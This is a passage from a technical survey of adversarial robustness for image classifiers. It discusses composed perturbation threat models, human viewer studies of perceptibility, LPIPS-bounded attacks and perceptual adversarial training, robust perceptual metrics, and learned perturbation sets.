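| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Composition, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Composition, learned order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on noise lowered accuracy under the colour changes and rotation to 21.3%, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary network. A defence can therefore improve on the standard benchmark while becoming less robust to other perturbations. Hsiung and colleagues also compared how ten leading RobustBench models ranked under AutoAttack and under their own attacks. The rank correlations were 0.36 and 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

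Training on the composition raised accuracy under all six steps from 3.7% to 21.8%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by seven points. The gain depended on searching for harmful settings during training. When Hsiung and colleagues instead applied the colour changes and rotation with random settings and then trained against noise, their best network reached 9.8% under all six steps. Networks of the same design trained on the full attack reached 20.1% with random orders and 21.9% with learned orders.

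On ImageNet, accuracy fell as the attacker combined more steps. The network trained on the composition was 51.0% accurate when the attacker could change only the hue, 38.9% when it could use all five colour and rotation steps, and 11.8% when it could also add noise. Accuracy under noise alone, using PGD, was 25.2%, so even for this network, adding the other five steps more than halved accuracy.

Combinations are easier to handle when they are not chosen to fool the network. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained networks on images with one kind of corruption at a time, then tested them on combinations not seen in training. Accuracy was far above chance for pairs of corruptions and still fairly good for three at once. These corruptions were not adversarial, so the experiment does not measure accuracy on the worst combination an attacker could find.

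Training on compositions remains unusual. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, reports that conventional methods generally focus on one perturbation type, and describes composed training as one of the exceptions. Even the bandit method of Wang and colleagues trains on one attack at a time. So does an earlier method they review, which favours the types the network is weakest against.

### Repeated steps and certificates

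Hsiung and colleagues used each type of change once. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023), Sun, Yao and colleagues let types repeat but divided the original limit among the repetitions. If rotation appears twice, each turn may be at most 5°, so the total stays within 10°. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for sequences that caused many errors while keeping the altered images close to the originals in ℓ2 distance. The algorithm combines and mutates the best sequences found so far.

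This raised the success rate against the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 35.5% to 49.1%. In an ImageNet example, repeating rotation and saturation lengthened the sequence from three steps to five and raised the success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%. Two small rotations should do little more than one larger rotation with the same total limit. The gain may mean that the original search had missed harmful settings, and that returning to the angle after changing the colours gave the search another chance to find them.

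Another possible reason is that a computer cannot rotate a picture exactly. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that interpolation and rounding prevent image transformations from composing exactly. Rotating a picture by 5° twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 10° once, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. Added noise does compose exactly, apart from the limits on pixel values, since adding 0.01 and then 0.02 is the same as adding 0.03.

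The mismatch makes robustness harder to certify. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A large enough majority proves that no small change to the image would overturn that answer. The proof for noise assumes that the attacker's change and the random change add up exactly. Because this assumption fails for rotation, Fischer and colleagues also had to bound the interpolation error.

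*General Lipschitz* (2023) also uses smoothing and certifies images against several changes at once. It certified 62% of test images against contrast changes of up to 40% combined with brightness changes of up to 0.4. When blur and shifts of up to three pixels were added, it certified 20%, even with the contrast limit lowered to 5% and the brightness limit to 0.1. None of the methods it was compared with could certify this four-part composition.

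## Whether combinations approximate the full imperceptible set

A composition includes images that none of its parts can produce, but a larger threat model is not automatically a better match for S(x). Jordan and colleagues argue that chaining several small changes approximates the "perceptual ball" around an image better than any single type of change does. Laidlaw and Feizi repeat the claim in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, citing Jordan and colleagues. Neither paper sets out the argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

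1. Each component, at the limit the researchers chose, is unnoticeable.
2. A chain of unnoticeable changes is still unnoticeable.
3. Each new component brings the threat model closer to the whole imperceptible set.
4. If a combined attack fools a network more often at the same measured distortion, the combined threat model is a closer match.

### Whether each component is unnoticeable

Neither paper tested whether viewers could notice changes within its limits. Laidlaw and Feizi call their noise and brightness changes "arguably imperceptible" if the limits are small enough. Laidlaw and colleagues later tested seven types of attack at several limits by asking people online whether the original and altered images were the same or different.

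| Change | Limit | Answered "different" |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 4/255 | 11% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 8/255 | 39% |
| Flow (StAdv) | 0.05 | 17% |
| Flow (StAdv) | 0.1 | 37% |
| Colour (ReColorAdv) | 0.06 | 42% |
| Colour (ReColorAdv) | 0.12 | 75% |

Both composition papers allow noise of 8/255, and 0.06 is Laidlaw and Feizi's limit for colour. Some people would probably call two identical pictures "different", so the true detection rates are likely lower. Even so, 39% and 42% are too high to take premise 1 for granted at these limits.

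Smaller limits can make noise imperceptible in some pictures. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers did no better than chance at spotting noise of 4/255 on photographs of faces. However, Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged most bird photographs at the same limit, so a limit that hides noise in one kind of picture may not hide it in another. Lowering the limits also weakens the attack, so the 9.7% accuracy that Jordan and colleagues measured under noise and flow together applies only to their full limits of 8/255 for noise and 1.6 pixels for flow.

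Numerical limits on flow can also let through images whose changes may be visible. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used flow fields to fool LPIPS instead of a classifier. They discarded every altered image with a large average pixel error, which left 3,327. They then looked through these and removed 601 (18%) because they were not sure the changes were invisible.

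### Whether small changes stay small together

To support premise 2, Jordan and colleagues argue that if people overlook small amounts of noise and small spatial changes, perception is probably also "robust to combinations of these types of transformations". But unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one, as when someone brightens a photograph slightly 60 times.

The perceptual distance of a combined perturbation depends on how its parts interact. Suppose noise and flow each reach 90% of the distance at which a viewer would notice a change. If the two distances add directly, as two rounds of brightening would, the total is 180% of the threshold. If they combine like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, the total is 0.9 × √2, or about 127%. The total stays below 100% only if one change partly hides or cancels the other, for instance if speckle disguises a slight bend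 in an outline.

This suggests leaving a safety margin when setting each component's limit. If the distances add directly, k components stay within the threshold together when each uses at most 1/k of it. If they combine at right angles, each may use up to 1/√k, which is 71% for two components and 58% for three. Setting each limit just below the point where people notice that change alone leaves no margin for combining them in either case.

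Ghildyal and Liu's pixel errors are close to the right-angled case. The average error was 1.58 levels out of 255 for flow, 1.28 for noise, and 2.19 for noise applied after flow. The right-angled rule predicts 2.03 for the combination, and direct addition predicts 2.86. Pixel error is a poor guide to visibility, but these figures give no sign that the two changes cancelled out.

The viewer data also give a rough estimate of how often people would notice combined changes. If people noticed each change independently, the rates of 39% for noise and 17% for flow would give 49% for both together, and adding colour at 42% would give 71%. Masking or subtracting false alarms would lower these figures, and faint changes that reinforce one another would raise them.

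A direct test would show the same viewers image pairs that differ by noise alone, by flow alone, by both together, and not at all. Nobody appears to have published such a test for composed attacks. All seven types in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues were single attacks.

### Lower computed distances

Jordan and colleagues instead used LPIPS and SSIM to compute how far altered images were from the originals. The altered images came from attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise and flow together. The table shows LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM multiplied by 100, so lower numbers mean a closer match in both columns.

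| Noise limit (levels) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.0% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding 0.4 pixels of flow to the full noise limit made the attack much stronger and slightly reduced both distances. Using half of each limit was also better than noise alone on all three measures. These results counter the objection that combining changes must make them more visible, but only for the weaker combinations. The strongest attack, which used both limits in full, had an LPIPS distance 46% above that of noise alone.

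Adding 0.4 pixels of flow to noise enlarged the threat model but reduced the average distance between the original images and those the attack found. The main loss function in these experiments stops rewarding further changes once the network gives a wrong answer. With flow available, the search can reach a wrong answer sooner and stop closer to the original. The largest possible distance did not fall, because the larger model still contains every image that noise alone can make.

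However, containment depends on every image in t(x), including those this search did not find. An attacker using a different loss function could submit a far more distorted image that is still in t(x).

In another experiment, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and searched for the misclassified image with the smallest LPIPS distance. The attack fooled a noise-trained network on every image, both when it could use only noise and when it could also use flow. The average distance was 0.231 with noise alone and 0.158 with both, about a third lower. The combination also scored better on SSIM.

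But noise without a limit can turn any picture into any other, so adding flow to it adds no images. A perfect search using only noise would have done at least as well as 0.158, so the improvement came entirely from better searching. Jordan and colleagues wanted, in part, a description of the perceptual ball that standard search methods can explore efficiently. The result supports that part, but it isn't evidence that the combination covers more of the ball.

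Laidlaw and Feizi found a similar pattern with ReColorAdv and noise. They varied both limits and found that combining the attacks raised LPIPS only a little, and sometimes lowered it. For a given error rate, a combination gave the lowest distance. Judging by eye, they also found that combined attacks tended to look less perceptible than single ones in their example pictures. Their attack uses the same type of loss function, so stopping early could explain part of this result too.

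### An attack that keeps pushing

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, an attack also known as DAASH, combine ten existing attacks, most of them based on norms, under a perceptual measure. The method works in stages:

1. Run every base attack on the current image. One extra option leaves the image unchanged.
2. Take a weighted average of the resulting images, with weights that add up to 1.
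3. Pass the average to the next stage, which has its own weights, and repeat.

The method chooses the weights by minimizing a loss equal to 1 − SSIM plus 1.3 times the network's confidence in the correct label. It adjusts the weights for 100 rounds, then uses the same weights for every image. Unlike the loss in the flow experiments, this loss still rewards lower confidence in the correct label after the network misclassifies an image.

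Adding stages increased distortion. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, success rates and distances changed as follows, with LPIPS again multiplied by 1,000. The middle column is the average of the success rate with no further defence and the rates against four methods that clean the image first, such as JPEG compression.

| Stages | Success, no cleaning | Average success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
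| 1 | 72.9% | 51.9% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 11.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 100.0% | 20.9 |

The attack's success rate was already near its maximum with two stages, but going from two stages to five increased the distance by 82%. Chaining can therefore raise or lower the measured distortion, depending largely on when the attack stops. Each ℓ∞ attack has a limit of 7/255. If each stage applies that limit relative to the image it receives, rather than the original, three stages can move a colour value by up to 21 levels.

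Nafi and colleagues report that DASH gets better perceptual scores than recent attacks designed to look natural, and Duhme and colleagues cite it as evidence that combining norm-based attacks gives "superior perceptual quality". The evidence again consists of computed scores, with no test on human viewers, and the measures do not always agree. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, DASH and an older attack that minimises Euclidean distance both succeeded on 99.8% of images before any cleaning. The DASH images were closer to the originals by LPIPS (16.1 against 20.6), but the older attack's images were closer by SSIM (95.4 against 93.2, where 100 means identical).

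DASH also provides little evidence about coverage. It has no fixed set t(x), because it penalises a low SSIM score without enforcing a minimum. Its base attacks all add noise, and an average of images inside one norm ball is still inside that ball. DASH can find better noise patterns, but it has no step that shifts a picture or bends an outline.

### New members and the share of the whole

The theorems about compositions do not say how many of the new images are imperceptible, or how many imperceptible images remain outside.

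This matters for premise 3 because a combined model can cover more of the imperceptible set and still be a worse approximation of it. Suppose a photograph has exactly 1,000 imperceptibly altered copies. A noise model includes 200 of them, along with 20 visibly altered copies. Adding flow brings in 60 more imperceptible copies and 280 more visible ones. Coverage rises from 20% to 26%, but the number of errors, counting both imperceptible copies left out and visible ones let in, rises from 820 to 1,040.

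Jordan and colleagues support their claim with an analogy to neural networks, which learn a complicated set, such as all pictures of cats, by composing many simple functions. They suggest that a chain of simple perturbations can approximate the perceptual ball in a similar way. But a network can do this because training fits its layers to labelled examples, and they did not fit their limits on noise and flow to images that viewers had marked as the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues later collected and released such judgments, which could help fit these limits, but each judgment covers only one type of change.

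No study appears to have estimated what share of the imperceptible set a combination reaches. A Venn diagram by Laidlaw and colleagues shows the share of test photographs on which an ℓ2 attack, StAdv and an attack limited by LPIPS distance each fooled a network. The LPIPS shape contains the other two and extends beyond them. This doesn't measure how much of the imperceptible set each attack covers, because a photograph counts once whether one of its altered copies causes an error or a million do. If noise and rotation each fooled the network on every photograph, their shapes would coincide, even though the noisy and rotated copies were almost entirely different images.

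One could estimate coverage by collecting imperceptible edits from people who did not know which perturbations were on the list, then counting how many of those edits the threat model includes. For a chain that ends with noise of up to 8 levels, checking an edit means searching for settings of the earlier steps that bring every colour value to within 8 levels of the edited image. The result would depend on how people made the edits, but it would measure coverage of those edits, whereas tests on held-out attacks measure how well a defence copes with unfamiliar changes.

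### What a stronger attack can tell us

Attack strength, which Premise 4 treats as a sign of coverage, also depends on the network. If a network converts every picture to greyscale, allowing faint hue changes that leave the greyscale picture the same adds imperceptible images to t(x) but causes no new errors. Allowing black rectangles can cause many errors without adding any imperceptible images.

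Comparing attacks at equal measured distortion is meant to rule out cases like the rectangles, but how well it does so depends on the measure, and LPIPS is a neural network that adversarial changes can fool. Ghildyal and Liu used sets of three pictures, a reference and two distorted versions, for which all viewers had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They then added noise of up to about 4 levels out of 255 to the closer version. Where LPIPS's original ranking had matched the viewers', the noise reversed it 78% of the time. The noise made LPIPS exaggerate a difference, whereas containment fails when a measure misses one. The result is still a reason for caution when an attack has optimised its images directly against LPIPS, as in the search that gave 0.158.

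The results with flow and colour show that defences can fail on images that are close to the original under a common distance measure, and that attacks using one type of change miss some of these failures. These results justify testing networks on combinations, but they do not show how much of S(x) the combinations leave out.

### Trimming with intersections

Unions and compositions can only help containment by keeping each component small. An intersection works in the opposite direction by allowing only changes that satisfy every limit at once:

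t(x) = t₁(x) ∩ … ∩ t_k(x)

An intersection of threat models can exclude all visible changes even if each threat model allows some, because one limit may rule out the visible changes that another allows. For example, an ℓ1 limit of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image lets an attacker switch four colour values from 0 to 255, which may leave bright dots. A limit of 16/255 on each value prevents that, but on its own it lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 16 levels. With both limits, the attacker can change only about 64 values by the full 16 levels.

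*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tested how much this kind of trimming weakens attacks. It kept the ℓ1 limit fixed and tried seven settings for the cap on the change to each colour value, from no cap down to 2/255. Three existing ℓ1 attacks searched for perturbations within both limits, using an exact projection after each step. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount, cuts any that still exceed the cap, and adjusts the shrinkage until the total meets the ℓ1 limit.

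In all 18 of the study's combinations of attack, dataset and network without adversarial training, a cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. At the tightest cap that did so, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. The cap of 4/255 that cut one attack's median LPIPS distance by about 68% also cut DISTS, a second learned distance, by 62%, but lowered the attack's success rate on an ImageNet network only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Most of these attacks' success therefore did not depend on the strong, concentrated changes that the ℓ1 ball allows.

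The search has to obey the cap from the start. When the researchers ran one attack without a cap and then clipped the changes in its finished images to 16/255, it succeeded on 3.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The same attack succeeded on 91.9% when they enforced the cap throughout the search, because it could spread the change over other values.

Adversarially trained networks gave less consistent results. Against two networks trained on ℓ∞ noise, one attack needed the full uncapped ℓ1 ball to keep 95% of its success. Trimming a threat model can therefore make a network look considerably more robust, and viewers would have to judge whether the perturbations in the excluded images were visible.

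The study's results also show that attack strength can be misleading for judging threat models, because a stronger measured attack can come from a threat model that covers less. On one ImageNet network, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every image allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the capped set cannot contain more errors. The success rate was higher because the search worked better with the cap.

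Intersecting threat models can only reduce coverage, because it removes any imperceptible change that breaks even one limit. A sensible design might first combine noise, flow and colour to reach more kinds of change, then remove the results that are too distorted overall. A cap on changes in colour values would not work for this second step, because it would reject a one-pixel shift. The final limit would have to measure noise, flow and colour on a single scale.

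## Replacing the list with a single perceptual distance

A single distance measure that covered noise, flow and colour changes would make a list of perturbation types unnecessary. The threat model could allow every image within some distance of the original, whatever kind of change produced it. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed such a model, with LPIPS as the distance that limits the attacker. Jordan and colleagues had earlier used LPIPS mainly to score images after an attack.

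### How LPIPS compares two images

Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in 2018, after finding that the activations inside an image classifier predict people's similarity judgements well. Activations are the numbers that a network's units output as they process an image. Each layer's activations form a grid, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. One channel might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green.

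The version that Laidlaw and colleagues use has four steps.

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, scale the channel values so that the vector they form has length 1.
3. Divide every value in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of the layer's grid. This stops layers with many positions from dominating.
4. Join all the values for an image into one long list, φ(x), and measure the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

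The result is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose one position has two channels, with values 3 and 4 for the first image. Step 2 scales them to 0.6 and 0.8. If the second image has values 6 and 8, step 2 gives the same scaled values, so this position adds nothing to the distance. If it has 4 and 3, the scaled values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the difference between the two images at this position has length 0.28. On a grid of 10 by 10 positions, step 3 reduces this to 0.028. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of features at each position, not their overall strength.

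The original version also weights the channels. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to a dataset called BAPPS, in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights because the unweighted distance also follows human judgements well.

### Two attacks inside the LPIPS ball

The neural perceptual threat model is

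t(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

An attack is self-bounded if the network under attack also supplies the activations for LPIPS, and externally bounded if a separate network does. For their main tests, Laidlaw and colleagues use activations from AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that every defence is tested against the same set of allowed perturbations. The usual limit on LPIPS distance is ε = 0.5.

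This set is harder to search than a norm ball, because neither the best small step nor the projection has a simple formula. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) approximates both. Let J be the matrix that describes how φ responds to small changes in each pixel. A small perturbation δ then has an LPIPS distance of about ‖Jδ‖₂, and PPGD looks for the δ that raises the loss fastest while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ within the step size. The answer points in the direction

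(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the ordinary gradient of the loss. Compared with an ordinary gradient step, this one moves further in directions that LPIPS barely registers. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so PPGD estimates the direction with a few rounds of a standard iterative method instead of inverting the matrix. If the new image lies outside the LPIPS ball, PPGD pulls it back with an approximate projection.

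The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the firm limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

L − λ max(d(x, x′) − ε, 0)

so the penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. λ starts at 0.01, and LPA multiplies it by ten each time the search ends outside the ball. After five searches, it projects the image if necessary.

Measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack searches for adversarial examples. Against one defended network, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with one projection method and 28.7% with another, while LPA left 4.2% and 2.4%. Testing with PPGD alone would have greatly overestimated this network's robustness.

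### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves the usual min-max problem with the LPIPS ball as t(x). It uses a faster form of LPA that raises λ during a single search and skips the final projection, so some training images lie outside the ball. In the self-bounded version, the network being trained also supplies the LPIPS activations, so the distance changes during training.

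Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured union accuracy against attacks that were not used in PAT's training. On ImageNet-100 there were five: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, changes to JPEG coefficients, StAdv and ReColorAdv. On CIFAR-10 they used the same attacks except the JPEG one.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Accuracy under LPA |
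|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ noise | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 noise | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of the four listed types | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

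On ImageNet-100, PAT with AlexNet doubled the union accuracy of ℓ2 training with no loss of clean accuracy, and self-bounded PAT did better still. On CIFAR-10, the comparison is with worst-type training (the "max" method), which had the advantage of training on every attack in the test. Self-bounded PAT roughly matched it in about a quarter of the training time. PAT with AlexNet gained 6.4 points of union accuracy but lost 12.4 points of clean accuracy.

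These gains depend heavily on how large the training perturbations are. Lowering the AlexNet version's limit on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 0.7 cut union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%. Self-bounded training lacked the projection step that keeps every training image within the distance limit, and adding that step cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%.

Larger training perturbations may also explain why PAT with AlexNet outperformed a network trained specifically on StAdv, reaching 64.5% accuracy under StAdv on CIFAR-10 compared with 53.9%. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the StAdv limit during training, the StAdv-trained network reached 76.1%. So PAT's higher accuracy in the first comparison does not show that LPIPS describes spatial changes better than StAdv does.

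### Vulnerable photographs and altered copies

Laidlaw and colleagues draw the norm balls and spatial models almost entirely inside the perceptual threat model. Their evidence is the Venn diagram from the previous section, in which the ℓ2 attack and StAdv overlap only partly but LPA covers nearly all of both. These overlaps help explain why ℓ2 training protects poorly against StAdv and why PAT protects against both.

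However, the diagram counts photographs rather than altered copies, and distances reported in the same paper suggest that many of the copies fall outside the LPIPS balls. On CIFAR-10, images from the four listed attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 from their originals, more than twice LPA's limit of 0.5.

### What viewers noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the threat model against human vision with the same-or-different test from the previous section. People saw each image for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between the two. The test covered the five attacks on the ImageNet-100 list, plus PPGD and LPA, each at three strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs in the paper, but their slides give a total of 21,000. When the two images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

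For each attack and strength, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. They concluded that the neural perceptual threat model closely matches the true perceptual threat model.

Their figures for PPGD and LPA cast doubt on that conclusion. At the same limit of 0.5, people answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs, possibly in part because PPGD's images stayed further inside the ball. But LPA's images are also in t(x), and people noticed many of them, so the ball at 0.5 is not contained in the imperceptible set. The 2.4% accuracy under LPA is therefore not an accuracy on imperceptible changes alone, although the paper describes LPA's images as imperceptible. Halving the limit reduced the rate for LPA to 14%, still well above the false-alarm rate.

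The true threshold ε* varies from image to image, but the limit ε is the same for all of them. Lowering ε would not change the fact that each image needs its own limit. If a pattern of noise becomes visible at a distance of 0.3 in a clear sky and 0.8 on a gravel path, any single limit will allow visible noise in the sky, exclude invisible noise on the gravel, or do both.

The correlation of 0.94 cannot rule this out, because it compares averages over many images. Suppose three attacks have average distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and people notice 10%, 40% and 70% of their images. The averages correlate perfectly, even if the distance does not predict which images people notice within each attack. Averaging also makes simpler measures look better than they are. According to the slides by Laidlaw and colleagues, plain ℓ2 distance had a correlation of 0.88, despite strong evidence against ℓ2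 balls as a model of perception.

*SCOOTER*, however, found that none of the measures it tested, including LPIPS, reliably tracked people's ratings of individual images across all six attacks. Those attacks made large, visible changes, and people rated each image on its own, so the result may not apply to faint changes that people see beside the original. But it shows that good agreement on averages does not guarantee the same on single images, and a threat model has to accept or reject images one at a time.

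### Fooling the distance

As the previous section noted, adversarial noise can make LPIPS overestimate a faint change. The LPIPS ball then excludes an image that people could not tell from the original. If LPIPS instead underestimates an obvious change, the ball includes a visibly altered image.

A small change to an image can easily produce a large LPIPS distance. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for noise that maximized LPIPS while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The distance exceeded 0.5 on nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images. They call this noise nearly imperceptible, but 39% of the viewers in the same-or-different study noticed noise of 8 levels, so some of it may have been visible.

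A test of DreamSim gives clearer evidence. This newer distance combines the features of three networks and was fine-tuned on human judgements. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered 500 ImageNet photographs with noise of ℓ2 size 1. Spread evenly over a colour photograph 224 pixels square, noise of that size changes each colour value by less than one of its 256 levels. The average DreamSim distance from the original rose from 0 to about 0.6, as large as the distance between photographs of quite different things.

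Even without an attack, a one-pixel shift, which norm balls fail to cover, can also disturb LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu redesigned parts of the network to tolerate such misalignments. In a later study of attacks, they found that every distance they tested was vulnerable, including older ones such as SSIM that do not use neural networks.

Less is known about the opposite error, in which a distance misses a visible change. *R-LPIPS* comes closest to a test, by using a more robust version of LPIPS to limit the attacker. With the same nominal limit of 0.5, LPA cut the accuracy of PAT with AlexNet on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%, compared with 9.8% under LPIPS. However, a limit of 0.5 on R-LPIPS can allow much stronger noise, since the noise that pushed LPIPS above 0.5 had a very small R-LPIPS distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the altered images as looking unchanged, but they show only a few examples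 and report no viewer test. The new attack may have found imperceptible changes that LPIPS excluded, or it may have succeeded because its limit allowed larger changes.

### Distances that resist attack

R-LPIPS is LPIPS with weights fitted by adversarial training. The training task was to predict which of two distorted patches people found closer to the original, while an attack altered one of the patches to cause mistakes. The resulting metric is harder to fool than LPIPS, but its robustness is not guaranteed.

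*LipSim* offers a proof. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing the input by δ can move the output by at most ‖δ‖₂. Its outputs also all have length 1, and the distance between two images is

d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists value by value and add the results. Altering x₁ by δ changes the distance by |⟨f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩|. The first list in this product has length at most ‖δ‖₂ and the second has length 1, so the distance can change by at most ‖δ‖₂. Tiny noise can therefore never produce a large distance.

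This guarantee implies that a LipSim ball of radius ε around an image contains the whole ℓ2 ball of radius ε, since the distance from an image to itself is zero. It doesn't show that the LipSim ball excludes visible changes, because the proof allows f to give two visibly different images the same output. The guarantee is also uninformative for a one-pixel shift, whose ℓ2 size can be about 15, because a LipSim distance never exceeds 2.

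Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method and got better results in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They adversarially trained the image network of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, against ℓ∞ noise of 4/255. They then measured the perceptual distance between two images as the distance between the network's outputs. In each test, the metric picks which of two images is closer to a reference, and its score is the share of picks that match people's. In the attacked columns, the attacker adds noise of up to 4/255 to the reference.

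| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, version with the widest safety margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

NIGHTS contains synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, viewpoint and the number of objects. BAPPS uses low-resolution patches with distortions such as blur, which are closer to the changes that matter for imperceptibility. On BAPPS, even the robust CLIP distance scored 29.2% under attack, while guessing would score 50%. Both datasets also record only which of two images people judged closer to a reference. A distance could match all these judgments without showing at what point people start to see a change.

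Adversarial training also made CLIP agree better with people on clean images, raising one network's score from 87.2% to 92.3% before any fine-tuning on NIGHTS. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a perceptual distance for similar reasons, citing evidence that distances between robust features follow human similarity judgements more closely. But robustness does not make vision human-like in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people with 17 leading robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 test images. The classifiers agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements, against a ceiling of 86–88% set by how well people agree with one another, and the more robust classifiers did not agree better. That study tested categorization, so it doesn't contradict the similarity results, but it is a reason to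 test each new distance on people.

### Learning the set from examples

Another approach does without a distance that works for all changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, each an original and an altered copy, and train a network to make similar alterations to new images. The network is a generator G, which takes an image x and a short list of numbers z that specifies the change. The learned threat model is

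t(x) = { G(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

An attacker can search this set with ordinary PGD on z, because z is constrained to a norm ball. A small change in z can still produce a large, structured change in the image, such as fog or a new shadow.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network summarises the difference between the two images in a pair as z, and the generator learns to rebuild the altered copy from the original and z. A penalty keeps each z close to what a third network predicts from the original alone, so that the values of z inside the ball correspond to plausible changes.

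Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. First, for every altered copy in the data, t(x) should contain an image close to it. Second, a random choice of z should produce such images with high probability. They proved that training the autoencoder well enough gives both. The first property measures coverage, and researchers can calculate it on pairs the generator has not seen. It resembles the coverage test on people's own edits suggested in the previous section.

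They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur and fog, and on photographs of about 1,000 scenes under 25 lighting conditions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on the learned set gave 94.6% accuracy on clean images and 55.6% under attack at the largest of three radii. Training directly on the corrupted images gave 90.6% on clean images and 17.8% under attack, and a network trained on ℓ∞ noise scored 23.6% under the same attack. In the lighting experiment, where the task was to identify the material in each part of a scene, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 35.4%. Under ordinary changes of lighting, it scored 41.7%, compared with 45.2% for direct training.

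These changes are perceptible because the corruptions were at their highest severity. The same method could learn from pairs that people cannot tell apart, but someone would first have to collect varied enough pairs. The pairs that people called "same" in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues all came from seven attacks, so a generator trained on them might learn little beyond those seven.

Containment is also a problem, because neither property penalises a generator for making visible changes. A set that contained every possible image would satisfy the first property perfectly. The generator can also blend changes from its training data, for example by moving gradually from fog to blur. Blends of imperceptible changes would need their own viewer test, just as compositions do.

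### Projected displacement

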